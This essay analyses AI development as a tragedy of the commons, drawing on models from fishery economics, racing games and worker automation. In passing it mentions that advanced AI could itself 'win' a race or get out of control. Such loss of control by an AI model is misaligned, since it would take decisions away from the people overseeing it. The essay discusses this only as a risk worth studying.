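# The tragedy of the commons in AI development: why competition may miss the socially optimal outcome

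## The commons problem and the meaning of a social optimum

A tragedy of the commons occurs when people share a resource and each uses it in a way that makes sense for them, but together they wear it down until all of them are worse off than they needed to be. Economists worked the idea out for pastures and fisheries. In artificial intelligence, several groups may likewise make sensible choices that add up to a result nobody wanted. A company that trains the most capable models (a frontier developer) may have good reason to hurry because its rivals are hurrying. A firm that buys AI may have good reason to replace staff with it. Users can also create this problem for each other. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three restaurant-booking systems in San Francisco each make phantom reservations to secure tables for their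 own customers, until booking stops working for anybody.

Some of the people who build these systems describe their own position in these terms. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes in the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which quotes the remark, describes executives and researchers who want governments or rivals to impose a restraint that no company can safely adopt alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." These statements are decent evidence of how developers see their situation but weaker evidence that it has this structure, since anyone in a race has some interest in blaming the race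 for their own choices.

### Cattle, fish and Hardin's essay

William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, published two lectures on population in 1833. In a passage reprinted by Econlib, he asked why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted" compared with those in adjoining fenced fields. He reasoned that a farmer who puts more cattle into his own full field gains nothing, because they eat grass his other animals would have eaten. On a common, the added cattle eat mostly grass that other people's cattle would have eaten, so a prudent owner keeps adding animals well past the point where he would have stopped on his own land.

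The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon came to the same problem through fieldwork. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) recount in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* that he surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island in the summer of 1951 and found that landings had not risen for years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced the waste to nobody owning the fish. A sole owner of a fishing ground would send out boats until the last one added just enough to the total catch to pay for itself. On an open ground, boats keep joining as long as the average boat's catch is worth more than the cost of a boat, even though others would have caught much of what each new boat lands. Entry stops only when the average catch barely covers the cost,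 and by then the fishery has lost its rent, the surplus it could yield over the cost of working it.

Gordon's algebra is short enough to follow. The fish stock $P$ falls as the catch $L$ rises, so $P = a - bL$. The catch depends on fishing effort $E$ and on the stock, so $L = cEP$. Each unit of effort costs $q$, and the fishermen keep $L - qE$, with fish measured in money. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

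$$L = \frac{acE}{1 + bcE}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the first boat on an untouched stock lands fish worth nine times its cost, so that $ac = 9q$. Profit is greatest at $bcE = 2$, where the extra fish from a little more effort are worth just what that effort costs. Under open entry, boats keep entering until the average catch, $L/E$, equals $q$, at $bcE = 8$. Compared with the profit-maximizing level, open entry uses four times the effort to land only a third more fish, and profit is zero.

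The name came later, from a 1968 essay in the journal *Science* by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In its most quoted section, *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share it. So he adds the animal, and then another, and so does everyone else. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He credited Lloyd but, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out, did not mention Gordon.

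*The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (Karpoff, 2021) argues that the omission did harm. Hardin was mainly writing about population growth, and he blamed the ruin of the commons on free choice and growing numbers of people in a limited world. Gordon blamed it on users being unable to keep each other out. On this account, even two fishermen who race each other to the best spot waste part of what the fishery is worth. Gordon's explanation is more useful for AI, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and Hardin's account might suggest that a handful is too few to cause a commons problem.

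Hardin described a commons with open access, but many real commons had rules. According to Econlib, custom on some old English pastures limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that manage shared resources in this way, and Hardin eventually said that his title should have included the word "unmanaged".

### Ten herders on one pasture

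Ten herders share a pasture. The more animals graze there, the thinner each one gets, so with $G$ animals grazing, each is worth $110 - G$. Keeping an animal costs nothing, and no herder can stop another from adding more.

Suppose each herder keeps 10. Then 100 animals graze, each is worth 10, and each herder's stock is worth 100, which makes 1,000 for the whole group. Does anyone want to change? A herder who adds an eleventh animal brings the total to 101 and the value of each to 9, and so has 11 × 9 = 99. A herder who drops to nine has 9 × 11, which is also 99. So everyone stays at 10. (In general, a herder whose neighbours keep $H$ animals between them earns $g(110 - H - g)$ from $g$ animals. That is largest at $g = (110 - H)/2$, and with $H = 90$ the answer is 10.)

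If one person owned the pasture and every animal on it, they would maximize the total value, $G(110 - G)$, which peaks at 55 animals. Each animal would then be worth 55 and the herd 3,025, about three times as much as when the herders compete, with little more than half as many animals. Split evenly, that would give each herder 302.5 instead of 100, with an average of 5.5 animals each.

The herders would not stay at 55 animals because each of them gains by adding another. A fifty-sixth animal is worth 54 and lowers the value of each of the other 55 by 1, so the group as a whole loses 1. But the herder who adds it owns only 5.5 of those 55 animals. That herder gains 54, loses 5.5, and comes out 48.5 ahead, while the other nine lose 49.5 between them. This division of the loss accounts for the whole gap between 1,000 and 3,025. It also explains why no herder cuts back alone once 100 animals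 are grazing. A herder who removed one would lose 1, and the other nine would gain 90 between them.

The number of herders matters a great deal to the size of the damage. Solving the same problem for different numbers gives:

| Herders | Animals in total | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 3,025 |
| 2 | 73.3 | 36.7 | 2,689 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 108.9 | 1.1 | 119 |

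Karpoff is right that two users are enough to cause waste, but on this pasture two users waste only a ninth of the value. A hundred waste almost all of it, which is Gordon's result. So even if AI developers share a commons, the loss might be large or trivial, depending on how many developers there are and how much of the damage each one bears.

### Externalities, games and taxes

The neighbours' loss of 49.5 from the fifty-sixth animal is an externality, a loss or benefit that someone's action brings to others and that the actor does not pay or get paid for. The pasture is a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to keep people out and each person's use leaves less for the rest. Fifty-five animals is the social optimum, the outcome a planner would choose after counting everyone's gains and losses with stated weights. Here the planner counts only the herders and weights them equally.

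The conclusion can reverse depending on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose the grass is plentiful, and each animal is worth $110 - G$ only because all ten herders sell in one market and drive the price down. The herders' payoffs are the same as before, but buyers now gain from the lower price. This is a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices or wages and so moves income between people without by itself wasting any. A planner who counted the buyers would want 110 animals, since in this example they cost nothing to keep, and an agreement among the herders to stop at 55 would be an ordinary cartel. It is also easy to mistake a pecuniary externality for a commons problem in AI. A developer that loses business to a rival's better model suffers a real loss, but its former customers may gain more than it loses.

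Ten animals each is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. It is a weaker thing than a dominant strategy, which is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. If the other nine herders kept 5.5 animals each, the tenth would do best with about 30. Now restrict every herder to two options, 5.5 animals or 10. One herder's earnings are then:

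| | The other nine keep 5.5 each | The other nine keep 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 5.5 | 302.5 | 79.75 |
| Keeps 10 | 505 | 100 |

Each herder does better by keeping 10 animals, whether the neighbours all keep 5.5, all keep 10, or are split between the two. Yet all ten herders prefer the outcome where everyone keeps 5.5 (top left) to the one where everyone keeps 10 (bottom right). This makes it a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which not cooperating is the dominant strategy for each player although all prefer mutual cooperation.

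*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI development has this form. It lists five conditions that a "structural tragedy" must meet: dominance, several independent actors, a yes-or-no choice that harms others, a better outcome for all under mutual restraint, and obstacles to enforcement. Dominance is arguably the condition most open to challenge, because a developer's best pace could well depend on what its rivals do. But the original pasture, where herders can keep any number of animals, has no dominant strategy and still loses two thirds of its value. Showing that racing is not always the best reply therefore rules out a prisoner's dilemma but does not refute the wider commons claim.

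The main alternative to the prisoner's dilemma as a description is the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate, and not cooperating is best if they do not. Hunters can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Once each hunter trusts the others to stay, nobody has a reason to leave. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player still gains by defecting, however much they trust the others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) relies on this difference in its model of firms that replace workers with AI. Automating is the dominant strategy in that model, so the paper concludes that communication alone cannot solve the problem. The stag hunt has some appeal as a description of the race between AI developers. An essay in Time points out that the winner of such a race may be the advanced AI itself, in which case rushing can be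 the losing move. Whether it is depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how much safety a slower pace adds and how bad it is to come second.

One standard remedy is to change the game's payoffs with a Pigouvian tax (named after the economist Arthur Pigou), a charge equal to the harm an action does to others, so that the actor takes that harm into account. On the pasture the right charge is 49.5 per animal, and each herder facing it would choose 5.5 animals. But the tax would also collect 2,722.5 of the 3,025 total, leaving each herder with 30.25, well under the 100 they had before the tax. They gain only if the revenue is returned to them in a form that does not depend on how many animals they keep. Herders can therefore have good reason to oppose a tax even when it is efficient.

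### Three ways to lack an optimum

The phrase "no socially optimal outcome" covers three different complaints about AI competition, and people who use it often slide between them.

The commons problem on a pasture is that the herders' individual choices lead to an equilibrium that differs from the social optimum, even though any herder could calculate that optimum. To show that AI development has the same problem, we need to establish what each actor gains by going ahead and how much of the harm falls on others.

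Sometimes, though, people disagree about what the optimum is, and part of the disagreement may be about facts. If one herder thinks that the value of each animal is $110 - G$ and another thinks the ground is more fragile, so that the value is $110 - 2G$, the first will calculate an optimum of 55 animals and the second 27 or 28. In AI the disputed quantity is often the chance of disaster. In October 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at between 10% and 25%, according to *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone who thinks the figure is a hundredth of that will want a very different pace of development, and better coordination between the two would not resolve their disagreement.

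People can also agree on every fact and still disagree about whose gains matter more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas represent this with a planner who maximises $\mu W + (1 - \mu)K$, where $W$ is workers' income, $K$ is the profit of firm owners, and $\mu$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Different values of $\mu$ can give different optima, and no calculation can show which value is correct. Some changes avoid this problem. A move from 100 to 302.5 for every herder is an improvement whatever the weights, so long as nobody else is affected. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas aim for a result of that kind. In their model, firms automate too much even at $\mu = 0$, where the planner cares only about owners. Such claims require far less moral agreement than, say, a claim that AI should make incomes more equal, but they rely more on the model.

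Finally, everyone may agree on the optimum and have no policy that reaches it. In the 1970s governments extended their exclusive fishing rights from three miles offshore to two hundred. That shut out foreign boats, but, as Hardin explains in his Econlib entry, each country still had to divide the fish among its own crews. Many governments limited the number of fishing days or the total catch, and crews responded by buying more boats and equipment to get their fish first. Such limits can protect the stock while crews still spend the potential profit on the race to catch it. An agreed pace for AI could fail similarly if developers can shift their effort into activities the agreement doesn't count, or if one government cannot bind another's companies. The gap of 2,025 between equilibrium and optimum on the pasture is then a poor guide to what policy can gain. The equilibrium should instead be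 compared with the best arrangement that people could actually run, including the cost of running it.

### What the commons is in AI

The word "commons" has at least three referents in arguments about AI, and the pasture fits some of them better than others.

One commons in AI development is safety from disaster. A developer that trains faster or tests less keeps the revenue and the lead but shares the added risk with everybody, just as Hardin's herder keeps the gain from an extra animal and shares the damage to the pasture. *What if we just didn't build AGI* describes a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. Everyone might privately think the race is madness, yet nobody wants to be the one who urges caution while others surge ahead. Overgrazing gives early warning because the cattle grow thin, but an AI disaster may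 arrive all at once.

Consumer demand is another shared resource. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a company that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on wages, while the worker's lost spending hurts every company in the sector. This harm comes through spending and prices rather than the loss of a physical resource like grass. Real waste is hardest to tell from a transfer of income when the harm comes this way.

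The remaining candidate for a commons is public knowledge, including the skills of the people who produce and check it. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) describes firms that cut entry-level jobs because they expect to hire experienced staff from elsewhere. This works for one firm but fails if every firm does it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* gives a medical example, in which junior radiologists learn from an AI system's annotations, doctors confirm its suggestions, and the system learns from the confirmations. Unlike grazing a pasture, reading an article leaves just as much for the next person. But the supply of people able to write new articles or notice errors in existing ones can run down, and those who rely on these people seldom pay for their training.

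## The view that racing developers spend too little on safety

A developer that hurries keeps the gain but shares the risk with everyone else, like a herder who adds an animal to the common. Caution also slows a developer down, because engineers and chips assigned to testing aren't speeding up the next model, so a careful developer is more likely to lose the race. The argument holds even if every developer knows the risks exactly and dislikes them.

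### Two developers and one prize

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If there is a disaster, the prize is destroyed and each developer loses 200, whichever of them caused it. The chance of disaster is 2% if the winner was careful and 12% if the winner hurried. A hurried developer beats a careful one 80% of the time, and two developers who behave alike each win half the time.

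If both are careful, each has a 49% chance of collecting the prize (half of 98%), which is worth 49 on average. Each also faces a 2% chance of losing 200, which costs 4 and leaves 45. Now suppose one of them hurries. It wins 80% of the time and 88% of those wins end well, so the prize is worth 70.4 to it. The overall chance of disaster has risen to 10%, because the careful developer still wins sometimes. That costs 20 and leaves 50.4. The careful rival has 19.6 from the prize, minus the same 20. One developer's payoffs are:

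| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45 | −0.4 |
| Hurries | 50.4 | 20 |

Hurrying has the higher payoff in both columns, so it is the dominant strategy. Both developers therefore hurry and get 20 each, when they could have had 45 each if neither had hurried. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the pasture example, with disaster risk in place of underfed cattle.

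When one developer starts to hurry, its careful rival loses 45.4. Of that, 21.4 is the part of the prize that shifts to the hurried developer. The remaining 24 is waste, made up of 8 because disaster destroys the prize more often and 16 in added expected harm. The hurried developer also bears another 16 of expected harm, but its larger share of the prize more than outweighs this.

So far the example has counted only the two developers. Suppose a disaster would also mean a total loss of 2,000 for everyone else. Society's expected payoff is then 50 if both developers are careful (90 for the developers, minus 2% of 2,000) and −200 if both hurry. The gap between careful and hurried development has grown from 50 to 250, but the developers' own payoffs haven't changed, so they make the same choices. The example leaves out any public gain from AI arriving sooner, which would have to exceed 250 to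 reverse the conclusion.

A developer that ignores harm to outsiders can spend too little on safety even without a race. A lone developer that could spend 10 to cut the risk of disaster from 2% to 1% would decline, because the cut would save it only 3 on average (1% of the 100 prize and the 200 harm). Counting outsiders, the saving is 23, so the spending would be worthwhile. Merging all the developers into one would therefore remove the pressure to hurry, but the remaining developer would still be less careful than the public would want.

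The argument applies better to some kinds of safety than to others. Customers notice when a model gives dangerous advice or leaks their data, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerable sums on preventing many kinds of accident, because doing so is hard to separate from making a better product. According to the paper, what companies neglect is forward-looking research on catastrophic tail risks (very unlikely events with enormous losses). Customers can't check whether a company has done enough of this research. A developer's total safety budget is therefore a poor test of the argument, because even a large budget could include very little of it.

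*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when rival developers deploy AGI and finds that making the potential catastrophe worse does not slow the race. The catastrophe hits all of them alike, so the risk appears in every developer's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines their timing.

In the two-developer example, only part of the risk is the same whatever a developer does. Against a hurried rival, a careful developer already faces a 10% chance of disaster, and hurrying raises it to 12%. Against a careful rival, doing so raises the risk from 2% to 10%, which is enough to deter hurrying if a disaster's harm to each developer exceeds 267.5. Above that level, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because hurrying is no longer the best reply to a careful rival. So the claim that risk never deters hurrying depends on developers having almost no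 influence over the total risk. That seems more plausible for a company in the middle of a crowded field than for one of two leaders.

### Rivals and what they know about each other

Formal work on this problem goes back at least to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models $n$ teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 1$, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

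The importance of skill depends on $\mu$. If $\mu$ is large, the teams differ so much in skill that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. If $\mu$ is close to zero, a team can beat nearly all the others by cutting safety slightly, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any safety precautions.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning goes up by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it was going to win with probability $1/n$ anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The two are equal at

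$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if that expression exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity both mean less safety. The $n$ gets there because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and in a larger field it wins less often.

When the capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its margin $\Delta$ over the team in second place. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety at least $\Delta$ below the leader's, so the leader can take precautions up to $s = \Delta/e$ before the second team would find that worthwhile. The leader can therefore be safe if its margin is big, but it drops nearly all precautions when a rival is close behind. In the remaining case, where each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams are the ones that take risks.

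With $\mu = 2$ and enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is higher with five teams than with two, and for two teams it also rises with each increase in knowledge. Neither pattern holds for all values of $e$ and $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 0.5% with five teams and 1.3% with two, because only a weak team takes risks and the best of five is rarely weak. If $e$ and $\mu$ are both 0.5, two teams run a risk of 67% when they know each other's capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own.

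Still, the result that people took from the paper was that information is a hazard. A later model shows that this depends on how much luck there is in the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up, with two states as the players, but drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. If the states' scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

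$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}},$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time at $m = 1$ and 95% of the time at $m = 6$. As $m$ grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

Learning a rival's capability then has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, because the laggard is unlikely to win and the leader is unlikely to lose, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open information is more dangerous than private information when $m$ is above about 6, and safer when it is below. When luck plays a large part in a close race, giving up some safety only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals keep most of their precautions.

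Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. If they are right, it would be dangerous for rivals to watch each other closely in a race to scale up a known method.

They also match their four combinations of information and distance to historical cases. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and Washington began treating its own delayed satellite programme as more urgent. In the missile race at the same time, Soviet leaders boasted without showing what they had. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases are decent illustrations but fairly weak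 evidence, because there is only one per combination and the danger in the missile race came from the number of weapons, whereas the model is about a new technology going wrong when someone first uses it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that both sides take fewer precautions if the loser's precautions, and not only the winner's, affect the chance of disaster. The other's caution partly protects each side, so each has less reason to take precautions itself. Safety can fall by half when neither side knows its capability and enmity is at its maximum. This result matters more for AI, where several companies release systems, not only the winner.

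### Firms that race for a losing prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider the number of competing firms and how much each has to spend. In their model, every firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom but slows the firm's arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then tends to come sooner and with a higher conditional doom risk, which is the chance of doom given that some firm has reached AGI.

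Why would a firm with more rivals put more of its budget into speed? A small calculation shows one way this can happen. (It is an illustration, much simpler than the model in the paper, and it ignores how soon AGI arrives.) Keep the prize at 100 and the harm to each firm at 200. Let a firm's chance of winning be proportional to the square of what it spends on speed, and let the chance of disaster, if it wins, equal the share of its budget that went to speed. With $N$ identical firms, one that spends 1% more on speed raises its chance of winning by $2(N-1)/N$ percent. That is 1% with two firms and 1.8% with ten, since a firm in a larger field has more to take from its rivals. The cost is that its own wins become more dangerous, by the same proportion however many rivals there are. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance:

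$$100(1-p)\,\frac{2(N-1)}{N} = 300p,$$

where $p$ is the share spent on speed and therefore also the risk of disaster. The left side contains $100(1-p)$ because that is how much better it is to win than to lose. Solving for $p$ gives:

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Expected payoff from winning | Expected payoff from losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25 | −50 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0 | −66.7 |
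| 10 | 37.5% | −12.5 | −75 |

With ten firms, even the winner has a negative expected payoff, −12.5. If it were the only firm and could choose only between building AGI at that level of risk and not building it, it would not build it. But with rivals it races, because if it dropped out, another firm would win at much the same risk, and the firm that dropped out would expect −75.

This is the critical market size that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify. Achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firm that does it when the market is smaller than this, but in larger markets firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. (The illustration's cutoff of four firms comes entirely from its assumptions and is not evidence of the real cutoff.) UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda on why firms would carry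 on: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would affect these firms whether or not they were in the market.

The effect of more resources on safety also depends on the cutoff. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner on average. In a market with few firms, some of the extra resources go to safety, and the conditional risk can fall. Above the critical size, more resources increase that risk. Nobody can therefore tell whether new investment makes AI development safer without knowing which side of the cutoff the industry is on, and this complicates several of the proposed remedies.

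The mechanism could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and keep building it. They may sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that stopping alone would achieve nothing. But a leader who thought the risk was small and found warnings useful would behave the same way, and so would one who believed their own company was safer than the others. In the illustration all the firms are identical, so that belief would be wrong for any of them.

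### When more competitors make the race safer

Polborn, who wrote that paper with two co-authors, had published nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of developers a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race between two or more developers and finds that two is the worst number and that extra competitors make the race less reckless.

Here each player $i$ chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, $x_i$. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger. But somewhere there is an unknown threshold, and if any player crosses it, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The chance of that is $F(x_{\max})$, which depends only on the least restrained player. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and stronger technology gives a better chance of winning. Player $i$'s expected payoff is

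$$U_i = [1 - F(x_{\max})]\,\frac{x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}}\,\pi_i - F(x_{\max}).$$

The loss from a catastrophe is 1, and $\pi_i$ is the value of winning to player $i$ relative to that loss. The larger $\alpha$ is, the more likely the strongest technology is to win.

The most reckless player determines the danger, so a more cautious player can loosen its restrictions a little and become stronger without adding to it. The cautious player therefore keeps loosening them until it is as reckless as the most reckless one. All players end up with the same level of restrictions, however differently they feel about the risk.

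A common activity level is an equilibrium only if no player wants to go further. The player with the highest $\pi$ is the most tempted to do so, and if that player is content to stay, so is everyone else. The most reckless player alone therefore decides whether a level is an equilibrium. A cautious developer that joins the race hoping to make it more responsible does not affect the outcome through its own restraint, which is a problem for any company founded on that hope. Maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a player who holds back when nobody else does loses strength without improving safety. Polborn's comparisons concern the least dangerous equilibrium and assume that players settle there.

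Even that one can be very dangerous. Suppose the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe ($\pi = 0.1$) and the risk rises in proportion to $x$. With two players and $\alpha = 3$, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7%. With $\alpha = 30$, where a small edge in strength nearly guarantees victory, it is 42%. Each player then accepts a 42% risk of losing 1 for an even chance of gaining 0.1 if there is no catastrophe.

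For ten players, Polborn's formula gives 2.6% and 21%. Those figures are too low because the formula only ensures that no player gains from a small increase in recklessness. At 2.6%, one of the ten players would gain by becoming about twice as reckless as the rest. Ruling out gains from large increases as well gives roughly 3.4% and 34%. More competitors still reduce the danger in this example, but by much less than the formula suggests when strength is decisive.

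Additional competitors help in Polborn's model and hurt in the race to be first, mostly because the models differ in whose carelessness can cause the disaster. In the race to be first, a firm's lack of precautions matters only if it wins. With ten firms, each wins a tenth of the time and discounts the danger accordingly. In Polborn's model, a player who goes further than the others endangers everyone whether it wins or not. The harm that player would suffer in a catastrophe doesn't shrink as more players join, but the gain from being slightly stronger does, because one player's edge is less likely to settle a contest among ten.

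The calculation in the previous table can test this, because it needs only one change. Keep the prize at 100, the harm at 200 and the same rule for winning, but let the riskiest firm's choice decide the chance of disaster instead of the winner's:

| Firms | Risk if only the winner's choice counts | Risk if the riskiest choice counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 8.4% |

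That single assumption is enough to reverse the effect of adding firms. (The right-hand column again takes the least dangerous equilibrium.)

The winner's choice of safety level matters most if the first AGI gives its owner a lead that nobody can challenge, so that the other projects stop or become irrelevant. The riskiest choice matters most if several companies run similarly powerful systems and any of them could get out of control. The present market looks more like the second case, since several developers release comparable models. But the people most worried about the race often expect it to end with one developer holding an unchallengeable lead.

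Polborn's result is not a reason to welcome new AI developers, because the calculation adds players while holding the most reckless player's $\pi$ fixed, and a real newcomer may be more reckless than any existing player. With $\alpha = 3$, adding a third competitor whose $\pi$ is 0.1, like the others', lowers the risk from 6.7% to 6.1%. Adding one whose $\pi$ is 0.3 raises it to 15.4%, and the two more cautious developers go along with the higher risk.

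### Developers that can stop or wait

In all of these models, developers choose only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that advance a technology over time and can each stop permanently at any point. The danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm would if it wrongly believed its rival's technology was frozen at its current level. Past that point, a firm that stops can count on the other to stop too, so neither has a reason to continue.

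The two limits can still be far apart. For one set of values that Fudenberg and Koh plot, the monopolist stops, by their formulas, at a technology level of about 1.9. The upper limit is about 3.5, where the danger per unit of time is nearly twice as high.

The upper limit fails when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while the other keeps racing, and the danger continues. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. This is consistent with the finding that information can be a hazard, because that finding concerns knowing how close a rival is, which can tempt a developer to cut safety. Knowing that a rival has stopped gives a developer a reason to stop as well. A developer could publish evidence that it has halted a training run without revealing how capable its AI systems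 are, and under these theoretical models, evidence of the halt would be safer to disclose.

Competition can also make developers too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares rivals with firms that maximise their joint profit, and finds that rivalry can make deployment too early or too late. A first-mover advantage pushes firms to deploy too early. But a firm can also learn about the risks by watching another deploy first, and if that information is valuable enough, firms wait and too few enter. The paper finds premature deployment more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. That is some reason to worry about companies that train similar models by similar methods. However, the comparison with joint profit leaves out harm to everyone else, so even firms that maximise joint profit could deploy too early for the public.

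## The view that companies replace too many workers with AI

Companies that use AI may share a different commons from the companies that build it, namely their customers' spending, most of which comes from wages. If every firm automates to cut its wage bill, together they may automate more than is good for any of them.

In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, Ganz (2026) traces the idea to Marx's view that competition forces firms into choices that undermine the system they all depend on, though he thinks the version about lost wages is closer to Keynes. A wage cut looks like pure gain to one employer, but if all employers cut wages, their customers have less to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas turned this argument into a formal model in *The AI Layoff Trap* in March 2026.

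### The layoff trap

The model has $N$ identical firms in one sector. Each firm chooses the share $\alpha$ of its tasks to give to AI. A task costs the wage $w$ if a person does it and $c$ if AI does it, so automating it saves $s = w - c$. Integrating AI gets harder as the easy tasks run out, so the model adds an integration cost that averages $k\alpha^2/2$ across all the firm's tasks. A larger $k$ means integration is harder.

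Workers spend a share $\lambda$ of their income on the sector's products. A displaced worker makes up a share $\eta$ of the lost pay through new work or transfers (the income replacement rate). Each automated task therefore takes

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

out of the sector's sales. The firms sell the same product at the same price, so this loss spreads evenly over all $N$ of them. If firm $i$ automates a share $\alpha_i$ and the average across all firms is $\bar\alpha$, the firm's profit per task changes by

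$$s\alpha_i - \frac{k}{2}\alpha_i^2 - \ell\bar\alpha.$$

The firm's own choice makes up only $1/N$ of that average. When it automates a little more, it saves $s$, pays $k\alpha_i$ in extra integration costs and loses only $\ell/N$ of its own sales. It stops where these balance. If the firms chose together, they would count the whole of $\ell$. The two results are

$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k},$$

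with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. As long as neither hits a limit, the gap between them is $\ell(1-1/N)/k$.

In one of the paper's illustrations, there are seven firms, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.30 per task, and $k = 1$. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. Then $s = 0.70$ and $\ell = 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. Each firm bears only a seventh of that loss, or 0.05, so it automates 65% of its tasks. The firms would do best collectively if each automated 35%, which would raise profit per task by about 0.061 compared with no automation. At 65% the gain is only about 0.016, so competition costs the firms roughly three quarters of the possible gain.

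Workers also do worse. Their income, including what they recover after losing a job, is 75.5% of its original level when firms automate 35% of tasks and 54.5% when they automate 65%. Because the extra automation hurts both owners and workers, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the loss a deadweight loss, meaning waste rather than a transfer from workers to owners. But 35% is the best level only for owners. Each automated task reduces workers' income by 0.70 and raises profit by at most 0.35, so a planner who valued a unit of workers' income at least half as much as a unit of profit would choose no automation.

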